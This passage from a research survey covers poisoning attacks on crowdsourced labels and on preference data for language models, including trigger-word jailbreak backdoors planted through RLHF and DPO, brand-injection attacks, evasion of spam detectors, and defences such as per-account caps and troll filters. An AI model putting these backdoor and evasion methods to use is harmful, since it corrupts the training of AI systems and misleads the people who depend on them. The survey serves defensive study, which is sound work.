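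The ranking of methods changed when the attackers lied only about selected questions (20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets). Dawid-Skene and a closely related model did worst on the targeted questions. Both models' overall accuracy stayed high and generally rose as attackers joined, because the attackers answered all other questions correctly. An employer who checked only average label quality would therefore have missed the attack and concluded that the new workers were improving the results.

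Miao and colleagues predicted that reputation filters like the soft-penalty algorithm would miss disguised attackers, since these filters trust workers who agree with the majority. In Tahmasebian and colleagues' test, that algorithm was among the weaker methods against constant lying but one of the two most resilient against selective lying. They attribute this resilience to the algorithm penalising attackers who form the majority on a disputed question. That explanation is doubtful, because the algorithm gives smaller penalties to workers on the majority side. A likelier reason is that it weights all remaining workers' votes equally, so attackers gain no extra influence from a good record.

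Disguise helps attackers only up to a point. When attackers lied at random instead of choosing targets, answering some questions honestly made them harder to detect and more damaging to the better aggregation methods. Answering too many honestly made the attack harmless, because the correct answers outweighed the lies. Attackers who targeted too many questions also became easier for Dawid-Skene to identify.

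These selective liars knew nothing about the other workers' answers or the aggregation method. They only had to know the right answers, as any competent worker would. With few attackers, this simple strategy did more damage to the targeted questions than an optimised attack with full knowledge, which gave up some damage to disguise itself better. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that attackers could realistically get full knowledge, but their results suggest that an attacker with a narrow target wouldn't need it.

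More recent robustness tests often leave this threat out. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated crowds with up to 40% adversarial annotators and found that Dawid-Skene had the lowest error, while majority voting degraded sharply. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, the corrupted workers gave bad answers throughout the job. Neither study shows that Dawid-Skene is safe against workers who lie only occasionally.

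### Five accounts and half the questions

In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the attackers saw a random set of questions. On many platforms, workers choose their own tasks, so an attacker can look for questions that honest workers already disagree on. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) simulates attackers who choose both which questions to answer and how to answer them.

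Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know which aggregation method the employer uses, so the attacker plans the attack against a stand-in, such as Dawid-Skene, and hopes it will work on the real one. They tested the attack on eight methods, using five malicious accounts that each answered half of the questions. They measured success as the share of correct answers that became wrong, which is a better measure than the number of changed answers.

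The attackers' share of the labels, calculated from the published dataset sizes, is much larger than their very small share of the workers. The last column gives the average success of attacks planned against the two statistical stand-ins.

| Task | Honest labels per question | Malicious share of workers | Malicious share of labels | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which event came first? | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
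| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Is the tweet positive? | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

In the product job, five accounts supplied nearly as many labels as 176 honest workers combined. The honest workers answered an average of 142 questions each, while each attacker answered over 4,000. A cap of 142 questions per account would have cut the attackers' share of the labels from 45% to 2.8%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting how many questions each account can answer than for the claim that 3% of workers can ruin a dataset.

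Gold questions would have helped less. In a separate test with two malicious accounts and ten gold questions, the attackers were more accurate than the average honest worker on the tweets (87% against 80%) and the products (91% against 79%). They were less accurate on the other two tasks, but only by about one question in ten, which is too small a gap for a short test to detect reliably.

The attack is "black-box" only with respect to the aggregation method. In the main tests, the attackers could still see the honest workers' answers. When they saw the answers to only 30% of the questions and labelled only those, they still did better than with Miao and colleagues' strategy. Chen and colleagues left defences to future work.

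### Shifting a numerical estimate

Some jobs ask for a number, such as a temperature or a score for how strongly a text expresses an emotion. The employer can combine the answers with a weighted average. One common method, called CRH, gives each worker the weight

ln(total squared distance of all workers ÷ squared distance of this worker)

where distance means how far a worker's answers are from the current estimates. CRH then recalculates the estimates with the new weights and repeats. As with Dawid-Skene, workers who usually agree with the result gain influence.

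*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapts the two-level attack to this setting. The attacker tries to move the estimates for chosen items as far as possible, but keeps every false value within the range of the honest ones so that none stands out. The attacker may leave a secure target alone, which helps the accounts look reliable on the others.

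The experiments used synthetic data, temperature forecasts for 88 American cities, and 700 texts that 38 workers had scored for emotion from −100 to 100. When attackers made up 10% of the workforce on the emotion data, the average squared error was 93.69. Its square root is about 9.7, so a typical targeted score moved by roughly 10 points on a 200-point scale. This is still a large shift, since each targeted text had one false score and ten honest ones.

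Such attacks seem to be effective because the workers collude. *RDPP-TD* (2025), which simulated people reporting measurements from their phones, notes that methods like CRH cope well with malicious workers who act separately, even in large numbers. When the malicious workers colluded, CRH performed well if they were 20% of the workforce but much worse at 40%.

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, the median of weighted averages, sorts the answers to each item, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose nine equally weighted sources report temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 40 and 40, and the two readings of 40 are false. The plain average is 24.6. With three groups of three, the false readings affect only the top group, so the group averages are 19, 20.7 and 34, and their median is 20.7.

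The second defence calculates how much the estimates would change without each worker's answers, then removes the most influential workers. To use it, the employer has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. An employer who guessed wrong would remove honest workers with unusual answers.

Both defences reduced the damage. Removing influential workers worked better, but it used information that an employer would rarely have. The median defence was weaker when there were many attackers. With 30% attackers, its error on the weather data was still 14.57, equivalent to a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees.

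### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Fang and colleagues didn't test either defence against an attacker who knew about it. Some of their simulated attackers reported the highest plausible value, and the others optimised their answers against CRH or a similar model without accounting for the defence. The two-level method could in principle target the defences too, since its inner problem can be any aggregation method. An attacker facing the median defence would concentrate on the middle group, and one facing the removal defence would keep each account's influence below that of the most unusual honest workers. Both would probably have to falsify their answers less, so the defences might still help, but the published errors are likely to understate the damage such attackers could do.

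Tahmasebian and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test by optimising a separate attack for each of the eight methods. Every method fell to zero accuracy with far fewer attackers than were needed when attackers always lied, and the neural network did only slightly better than the others. This is a worst case in which the attacker knows both the method and all the answers, but it suggests that a method that withstands one fixed attack may not be secure against others.

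Collecting more answers per question helped in nearly all of these experiments. It raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, though it doesn't make lies easier to detect.

### Hiring a crowd to lie

In these simulations, every malicious worker costs nothing to employ and follows instructions perfectly. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tested whether real workers would cooperate. They posted two tasks on Mechanical Turk under different employers' names, each paying five cents. In the first task, they sent workers to the second, which was to type the text in an image. Sometimes they also used the first task to tell workers what to type or ask them to report back what they had seen. The study had 1,140 participants.

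When the first task asked for nothing improper, 73.8% of workers came back to complete it. When it asked them to copy the details from an obviously fake credit card, 62.1% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 32.8% did when the task showed a realistic photograph of a card. Many workers therefore refused, but the theft succeeds if even one worker copies the card number.

Changing an answer requires more cooperation. One image showed the word "fun", handwritten so unclearly that most people guessed "gun". Workers told to type "sun" were as willing to finish the task as those given no special instruction, and "sun" became the most common answer. Another image clearly showed the word "length". Significantly fewer workers completed the task when told to type "sun" for that image, and only 28% gave the false answer, while the others typed "length".

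At those rates, an attacker who paid 100 people to lie about the clear image would get 28 false answers and 72 correct ones, which would strengthen the correct majority. The same budget would probably change the answer for the unclear image, where few recruits would realise they were doing anything wrong. Simulated attackers also do best on disputed questions, because honest votes are split there. With real recruits, attackers have the further advantage that people are more willing to cooperate on these questions.

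An attack that openly recruits workers to give false answers is also easy to discover. Some workers went out of their way to contact the researchers about the attack task, and Lasecki and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report such requests.

The experiment can't show what effect higher pay would have, or why people refused. No one was asked to keep up a disguise over hundreds of questions, which would take far more commitment than typing one wrong word.

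### Paid campaigns on Weibo

Commercial manipulation shows that some people will do this kind of work repeatedly. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014) studied two Chinese websites that paid people to follow accounts or repost messages on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter. They collected 20,416 campaigns, containing just over a million tasks, from about three years of public records. They traced these to 34,505 Weibo accounts, 5,558 of which Weibo had already blocked.

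Workers who did more than 100 tasks made up 8.9% of all workers but did 90% of the tasks. Many already disguised their accounts by using software to fill them with ordinary posts on popular topics. More than three-quarters of the accounts were at least a year old, and most had more followers than accounts they followed, so they lacked the usual signs of spam accounts.

The workers were less successful at imitating normal social interaction, and two-thirds exchanged comments with at most one other person. They also posted in bursts and at regular intervals, and rarely used a phone. Wang and colleagues trained several classifiers on 35 such features. The best, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), was about 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate for workers with more than 100 tasks.

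Those figures come from tests in which half the accounts belonged to paid workers. On a real network almost all accounts belong to normal users, so false alarms matter more. When tuned to flag fewer than 0.1% of normal users, the detector for frequent workers still caught 92% of those workers. But Weibo had more than 500 million users, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people.

Wang and colleagues then simulated evasion by changing the features of real accounts to match those of typical users. If each worker somehow knew the best features to change, changing one let 20% to 50% escape detection, depending on the classifier, and changing five let 99% escape. When workers changed features at random, fewer than 40% escaped even with 15 changes. Workers who knew how normal users behave, but not how the classifier worked, could change their most unusual features first. With 15 changes, up to 98%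 of them escaped the most vulnerable classifier. The detectors for frequent workers were easier to evade than the general ones, even though they were more accurate.

The websites could also corrupt the detector's training data, because their own public records are the obvious place for Weibo to find examples of paid workers. In another simulation, the operators added innocent accounts to those records. When the records contained as many innocent accounts as real workers, the false-alarm rate of the random forest rose by more than ten percentage points, while that of the most resistant classifier rose by less than five. The damage was greater when the operators chose innocent accounts that shared a trait, such as receiving many comments, because the detector then learned to suspect other users with it. An employer who trains a spam detector on past bans would face a similar risk if some of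 those bans were mistaken.

Making all the workers behave more normally did less damage, raising error rates by about four percentage points at most. It would also have had greater drawbacks for the websites. Slowing workers down to avoid bursts would reduce output, and rejecting suspicious-looking accounts would leave fewer workers. Genuine conversations are even harder to produce on demand.

Disguise costs an attacker much less in a labelling job than on Weibo, because the job pays for every honest answer that builds up a good record, while an ordinary Weibo post earns a paid worker nothing. The Mechanical Turk experiment suggests that recruiting strangers to tell obvious lies is inefficient and hard to keep secret. The more plausible threat is therefore a few committed people who run several accounts and do mostly good work.

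## Annotators who poison preference data for language models

Preference datasets often record only one annotator's judgement for each comparison of model answers, so if that annotator lies, there is no other judgement to outvote the false label. The label goes straight into the training data, and the damage depends on how much of its effect survives the later stages of training.

### From a false label to a changed model

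Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, followed a malicious annotator's labels through all of RLHF. Safety annotators ordinarily write prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, then choose the more harmless of two responses. The malicious annotator adds a secret trigger word to each prompt and marks the more harmful response as better. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any that contain the trigger. Harmful prompts don't expose the attacker, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

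Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by editing an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to a random share of the comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters in the usual stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught each model to imitate the preferred responses, and was followed by reward modelling and then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers call the language model at this last stage the policy.

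The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons with the trigger in the prompt in which the model scored the harmless response higher.

| Share poisoned | False labels | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
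| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two model sizes, 212 false labels cut the reward model's accuracy with the trigger present from 75% to 44%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 74% and 77%, so an ordinary test of the reward model would not have revealed the poisoning.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished models 224 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned about 5% of the data.

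### Why policy training weakens the attack

When 0.5% of the data is poisoned, the reward model's accuracy of 44% means that it still scores the harmless response higher in 44% of triggered comparisons. This is close to chance, so the reward does little to push the policy towards harmful responses. When 5% is poisoned, the reward model scores the harmful response higher about 72% of the time, and by a wider margin.

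The attacker also loses control of the responses during PPO. The comparisons contain prewritten harmful text, but PPO can only reward harmful answers that the policy generates itself. Suppose the policy initially gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 100, and PPO uses every prompt once. With 5% of the data poisoned, the reward model scores about 21 harmful answers to triggered prompts. With 0.5%, it scores about two and gives them barely higher rewards than harmless ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also counteracts such a small difference in reward.

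Longer training and narrower goals both helped the attacker. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor failed after one pass of PPO but appeared after two. It also appeared at 3% when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though this narrower backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

PPO also made a successful backdoor more general. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the backdoor worked on new prompts and topics after PPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning alone on the poisoned data.

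A share of 5% is large but plausible. If 40 contractors divided the work evenly, as in the earlier InstructGPT example, two of them could supply it. But they would have to put the same trigger in every prompt and falsify every label, and Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody was checking. Their models were also crude. Many of the safe answers were evasions such as "Sorry, what?", so the 5% threshold may not hold for a polished chatbot.

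In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels that contributed most to a reward model's ability to judge safety. Its safety score fell substantially, while its score for ordinary chat changed little. They didn't train a policy with that reward model, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot would have become unsafe.

### When policy training strengthens the attack

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning amplified poisoned preferences. Their attacker wants the model to praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or refugees, without needing a trigger. The attacker adds preference pairs to a public dataset and writes some of the responses, which gives far more control than only ranking responses.

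They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset derived from Reddit votes and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset. They used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the policy generates 32 answers to each prompt and learns from the one the reward model scores highest. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers after three rounds.

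The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Praise was easier to produce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the target appeared favourably in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers. Such a model would mention Coca Cola in reply to almost any question, and users would notice immediately.

The two studies' results probably differ because Baumgärtner and colleagues' fine-tuned model already produced the behaviour the attacker wanted before reinforcement learning. Their attack succeeded whenever that model made the attacker's intended mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, a batch of 32 independent answers contains at least one mention 83% of the time, so the reward model usually has one to reward. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, fine-tuning hadn't produced a general backdoor, and only prompts containing the trigger gave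 the reward model a chance to reward one.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, found a similar limit in image generators. Their attack, BadReward, poisons 2% of the preference pairs so that an ordinary word in a prompt produces something the user didn't request, such as a bald man for the word "CEO". With reinforcement learning, most of their attacks put the unwanted feature in 52% to 93% of images. The exception was an attempt to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in an anime style. The clean model had drawn no such cats in 256 attempts, and the poisoned model drew them only 2% of the time.

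### Comparing the attacks

An attacker may have a less conspicuous aim than harmful answers or advertising. *RLHFPoison* (2023) introduced RankPoison, in which an annotator flips selected labels so that the reward model favours longer responses. The trained model wrote noticeably longer answers without becoming much less aligned in other respects, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). An employer would struggle to distinguish these labels from those of an annotator who honestly prefers detailed answers.

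In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open models trained with DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewriting the preferred response to mention a brand or a political subject. Averaged over four subjects, mentions in response to triggered prompts rose by only 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model, Yi-1.5-9B, but by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size did not reliably predict vulnerability. The increase was 67 points in the 7B version of Llama 2 and 12 in the 13B version.

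In the other PoisonBench attack, Fu and colleagues added a trigger to 5% of the prompts and swapped the labels to damage one quality at a time, without rewriting any responses. With the trigger present, the models' helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but their honesty fell by at most 12.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) carried out the trigger attack on models trained with DPO, using the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. They compared an attacker who falsifies random pairs with one who falsifies the most influential pairs in the whole dataset.

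Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied how an attacker could choose which preference labels to flip. They used a simplified version of DPO in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label then changes the training signal by the same amount whatever the model has already learned. An attacker who knows the whole dataset can therefore calculate these changes before training and look for a set of flips whose changes add up to the desired result. In tests on synthetic data and the Reddit dataset, success depended heavily on which combinations of flips were available.

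| Study | What the attacker can do | Share poisoned | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Add a trigger and flip random labels | About 5% | RLHF with PPO | Backdoor works on new harmful prompts |
| *RLHFPoison* | Flip selected labels | A selected subset | RLHF | Longer answers |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add pairs and write responses | 1% or 4.6% | RLHF with best-of-N | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
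| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Add a trigger and flip random labels | 4–5% | DPO | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Add a trigger and flip the most influential labels | 0.5% | DPO | Similar harm with far fewer false labels |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flip the most influential labels, with no trigger | 25% | DPO | Generally more harmful answers |
| Fu and colleagues | Add a trigger and rewrite responses | 3% | DPO | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
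| Fu and colleagues | Add a trigger and swap labels | 5% | DPO | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Flip any labels, knowing all the data | No fixed share | Simplified DPO | Depends on the available flips |

An attacker who can add a trigger, write responses or choose pairs from the whole dataset needs to poison much less data than one who can only rank responses. Without a trigger, even the well-informed attacker in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment had to poison a quarter of the data to make the model generally harmful.

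### Is DPO more exposed than RLHF?

DPO omits the stage that protected Rando and Tramèr's policy. The training data already contains the harmful response, so the policy doesn't have to generate one by chance and receive a reward for it.

The main evidence that this makes DPO easier to poison is Pathmanathan and colleagues' result with 0.5% of the preference pairs poisoned. They asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored 3.42 when the poisoned 0.5% was carefully chosen, compared with 2.26 when it was picked at random. Random poisoning had to reach 4% of the pairs to give a similar score, 3.43.

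To find the influential pairs, the attacker trains a clean model on everybody's data and picks the pairs in which that model most strongly separates the preferred response from the rejected one. An annotator has no access to the other annotators' work and normally can't choose which comparisons to judge. Using a different model to find the pairs may not help either. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

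DPO required 4% to 5% poisoning when the pairs were chosen at random, about the same as PPO. The popular comparison of 0.5% for DPO with 4% for PPO is therefore between a well-informed attacker and an uninformed one. Choosing the pairs still seems to help an attacker more against DPO than against PPO. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the data by choosing the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness did slightly less damage to the 7B reward model than random poisoning.

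Duan and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they used the same poisoned share and targets for DPO and online reinforcement learning. DPO produced the unwanted feature more often in 8 of 12 cases. Averaging their results gives 73% for DPO and 67% for reinforcement learning. The difference is small, and it comes from image generators.

DPO can also weaken an attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the DPO pairs taught models to speak negatively about AI whenever the topic came up. The preference carried over only partly to the models' answers to new prompts. Because DPO works on relative probabilities, it can make a response 100 times more likely and still leave it too rare for users to see.

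Theory suggests the opposite for attacks that aim to move a model far from its starting point. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed simplified versions of RLHF and DPO. Their results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the attacker's target gets further from that model.

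DPO is therefore probably more vulnerable to an attacker who can see and alter the whole dataset, such as an insider. The evidence for a difference is much weaker when the attacker is an ordinary annotator.

### Does the share or the number matter?

A developer can make an attack harder by collecting more honest feedback if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of examples.

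*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports the view that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, when a model first learns from huge quantities of text. The number of poisoned documents required stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

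Nika and colleagues' proof seems to contradict this. Their attacker adds preference pairs to an existing dataset to impose a complete target policy. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Both results can be right because the attackers have different goals. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in honest data, so adding more honest data provides almost no evidence against it. But an attacker who wants to change the model's general behaviour has to overcome honest examples of that same behaviour.

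Suppose 500 honest records on the egg question favour the one-week answer by 450 to 50. An attacker who wants a tie has to add 400 false records. With 5,000 honest records in the same proportions, the attacker needs 4,000. But if the attacker's records all contain a nonsense word that no honest prompt uses, they are the only evidence about prompts with that word, whether there are 500 honest records or 5,000.

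An attacker needs fewer flipped labels than added records, because each flip removes an honest record as well as creating a false one. In the smaller egg dataset, 200 flips produce a tie. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai similarly call label flipping practically plausible because it doesn't require injecting many new pairs. A paid annotator can achieve the same effect by lying about assigned comparisons.

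But flipping doesn't escape the dependence on dataset size. In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants to reach a target exactly must flip at least

‖g‖/(2β)

labels. Here g measures how strongly training on the clean data would push the model away from the attacker's target, and β is the constant that DPO uses to scale its scores. Doubling the amount of similar honest data roughly doubles g, and with it the minimum number of flips.

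The language-model experiments don't show whether poisoning in RLHF depends on the share of poisoned pairs or their number. Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of mentions of the target rose linearly with the poisoned share, and concluded that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. Their formula for Llama 3 8B and mentions of Tesla suggests that very small shares have little effect. It predicts a mention in about 0.1% of answers at 0.5% poisoning, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. However, they varied the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with it.

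Rando and Tramèr argue that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes of PPO with 3% poisoning exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the reward model trained on 3% poison was also weaker, which could explain the result by itself. Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded with less than twice as many poisoned pairs in a dataset eight times larger, but they didn't look for the minimum number needed in either dataset.

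A better test would put the same number of triggered pairs into preference datasets of different sizes and follow each dataset through PPO. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't assume that a larger dataset protects against backdoors.

### How developers obtain preference data

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 text-to-image models released since mid-2023 to see how many would be exposed to this kind of attack. They couldn't establish whether four used RLHF. Of the other ten, none of the five released up to May 2025 had reported using it, but all five released since August 2025 had. The later five came from Alibaba (which made two), ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan. The survey relies on what companies disclose, so a model whose maker doesn't mention RLHF may still have used it.

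Duan and colleagues also examined how developers obtain preference data. One source is large-scale crowdsourcing, which supplied the 44,900 comparisons in their own experiments. Platforms check workers with gold questions and give each worker a trust score. Some developers replace human raters with AI judges, and some filter the results for clear preferences, good text and variety. None of these filters is designed to detect an attacker whose pairs are clear, well written and varied.

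The survey doesn't show how easily an attacker could join such a workforce. Duan and colleagues describe this access as a premise of their threat model, not a verifiable fact. For language models, the vendors' interviews and identity checks described earlier make it harder to join under several names, but an attacker could bypass the vendors through public preference datasets.

Real cases of bad feedback don't necessarily involve poisoning. The spam in the leaked Scale AI documents, for example, isn't evidence that anyone wanted to change a model. In the poisoning experiments, researchers created the false data themselves, so they measured what an attacker could achieve but not how often anyone tries.

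### Simple countermeasures

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses, but didn't test this. It should work well against their attack. Suppose attackers make up 5% of the annotators, and the developer assigns the ranking at random. The attackers can put the trigger in 5% of the prompts but will rank only 5% of those themselves, so the poisoned pairs fall to 0.25% of the data. Honest annotators rank the other triggered prompts, producing 19 honest labels for every false one. The honest labels teach the reward model to ignore the trigger.

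Separating the two jobs doesn't help if the attacker waits for prompts on an ordinary topic, because honest people will write them anyway. It also doesn't help much against an attacker who supplies the responses. In BadReward, the attacker alters a good image almost invisibly, so that the reward model's image encoder encodes it as something else, and pairs it with a worse image. Honest raters then choose the altered image because it looks better. In Duan and colleagues' blind test, the majority of three annotators gave the label the attacker wanted in 110 of 120 pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious. The attack requires knowledge of the encoder but no dishonest rater. Developers can largely prevent it by generating all the responses themselves.

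Rando and Tramèr also assume that the reward model and PPO use the same prompts. With different prompts, the trigger would rarely or never appear during PPO, so the policy would have little chance to learn what the trigger does. They didn't test this either.

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend using different data sources for fine-tuning and for training the reward model. They used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policy's answers, and it seldom selected one containing the mentions the attacker wanted unless most of the answers did. They didn't train the policy further on the selected answers, so the experiment supports the recommendation but doesn't show how well it would work in a full training run.

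A developer can also search for unusual phrases that recur in one annotator's prompts. Fu and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 8B raised mentions by 5 to 97 percentage points, depending on the trigger, and phrases that seemed out of place tended to work best. The search would therefore catch many of the most effective triggers, but it would miss some ordinary ones, such as a single common word that raised mentions by 57 points. Removing an exact phrase may also leave variants active. Models that learned to respond to prompts stating the year as 2024 or 2025 behaved similarly when the year was 2026 or 2027.

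Automatic filters have done worse. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that were hardest for the model to fit, but this missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the easiest 10% caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been carefully chosen, but few of those chosen at random. The best of six filters that Duan and colleagues tried caught 24% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of honest ones. In PoisonBench, training with a version of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

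Limiting how much each person contributes is easier. If an attack requires 5% of the data and no account may supply more than 0.5%, the attacker needs at least ten accounts. As in labelling jobs, the limit helps only if the employer can stop one person from opening all ten.

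## Users who manipulate votes and ratings

Companies have less control over users than over workers, because users have no contract and can easily replace a lost account. Chatbot users also write the prompts, can ask again until they get a suitable answer, and decide whether to vote on it.

Most users rarely vote, so a few who vote constantly can have a large effect. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in 2022. Users rated only about 4.5% of its messages, so someone who rated every message would have voted at about 22 times the average rate.

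Microsoft's chatbot Tay, probably the best-known case of users corrupting an AI system, is poor evidence of poisoned feedback. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. In March 2016 it posted racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users produced some of these tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which doesn't require the model to learn anything. Tay generated other offensive tweets itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability" but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, didn't explain what the vulnerability was. The public accounts therefore don't show whether users changed Tay's training or only its output.

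Gmail provides clearer evidence. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes attacks that he and his colleagues at Google saw on its spam filter. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to train the filter to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail users can report only the mail they receive, so the spammers presumably controlled the receiving accounts. Bursztein doesn't say how much the reports affected the filter.

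Bursztein recommends three defences. The developer should limit how much of the training data a few accounts or IP addresses can supply, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. It should also run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and compare the results, and refuse to release a filter that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. A slow attack could pass the comparison with the old filter, because each new filter would differ only slightly from the last, but the fixed test set would eventually reveal it. Limits per account encourage attackers to get more accounts, and he notes that black-market forums routinely sell them.

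### Filtering out trolls

None of these defences identifies which users are lying. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tries to do this for chatbot users. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier learns to recognise unsafe messages from messages and labels supplied by users, some of whom are trolls. Crowdworkers wrote the messages, but Ju and colleagues simulated the trolls by assigning the messages to imaginary users and changing the labels.

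Each run used 200 training messages from about 20 users, half of them trolls. A standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues then measured the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight.

The simplest filter checks each message separately. It divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. After doing this for every part, it removes each message whose label differs from the prediction. A per-user filter uses the same predictions but removes all messages from any user whose labels differ too often. A combined filter removes all messages from the worst users, then suspicious messages from everyone else.

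The table shows the classifier's error rate with each filter. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the developer knew exactly which data to remove.

| Trolls | Their behaviour | No filter | Per message | Per user | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Give false labels to ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
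| Master | Give false labels to difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Send only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against most trolls. Users who give one false label usually give more, so a user's other labels help show whether a doubtful one is false. Removing users entirely worked less well by itself, because it also discarded correct labels from part-time trolls. Against standard trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were legitimate.

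Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each label based partly on the label and partly on the user's record. Suppose the model gives a label a 60% chance of being correct, but the user's other labels average 20%. With equal weights, the label scores 40%, and the filter removes it if the cut-off is above 40%. This method cut the error rate with standard trolls to 15% and did no harm when every user was honest.

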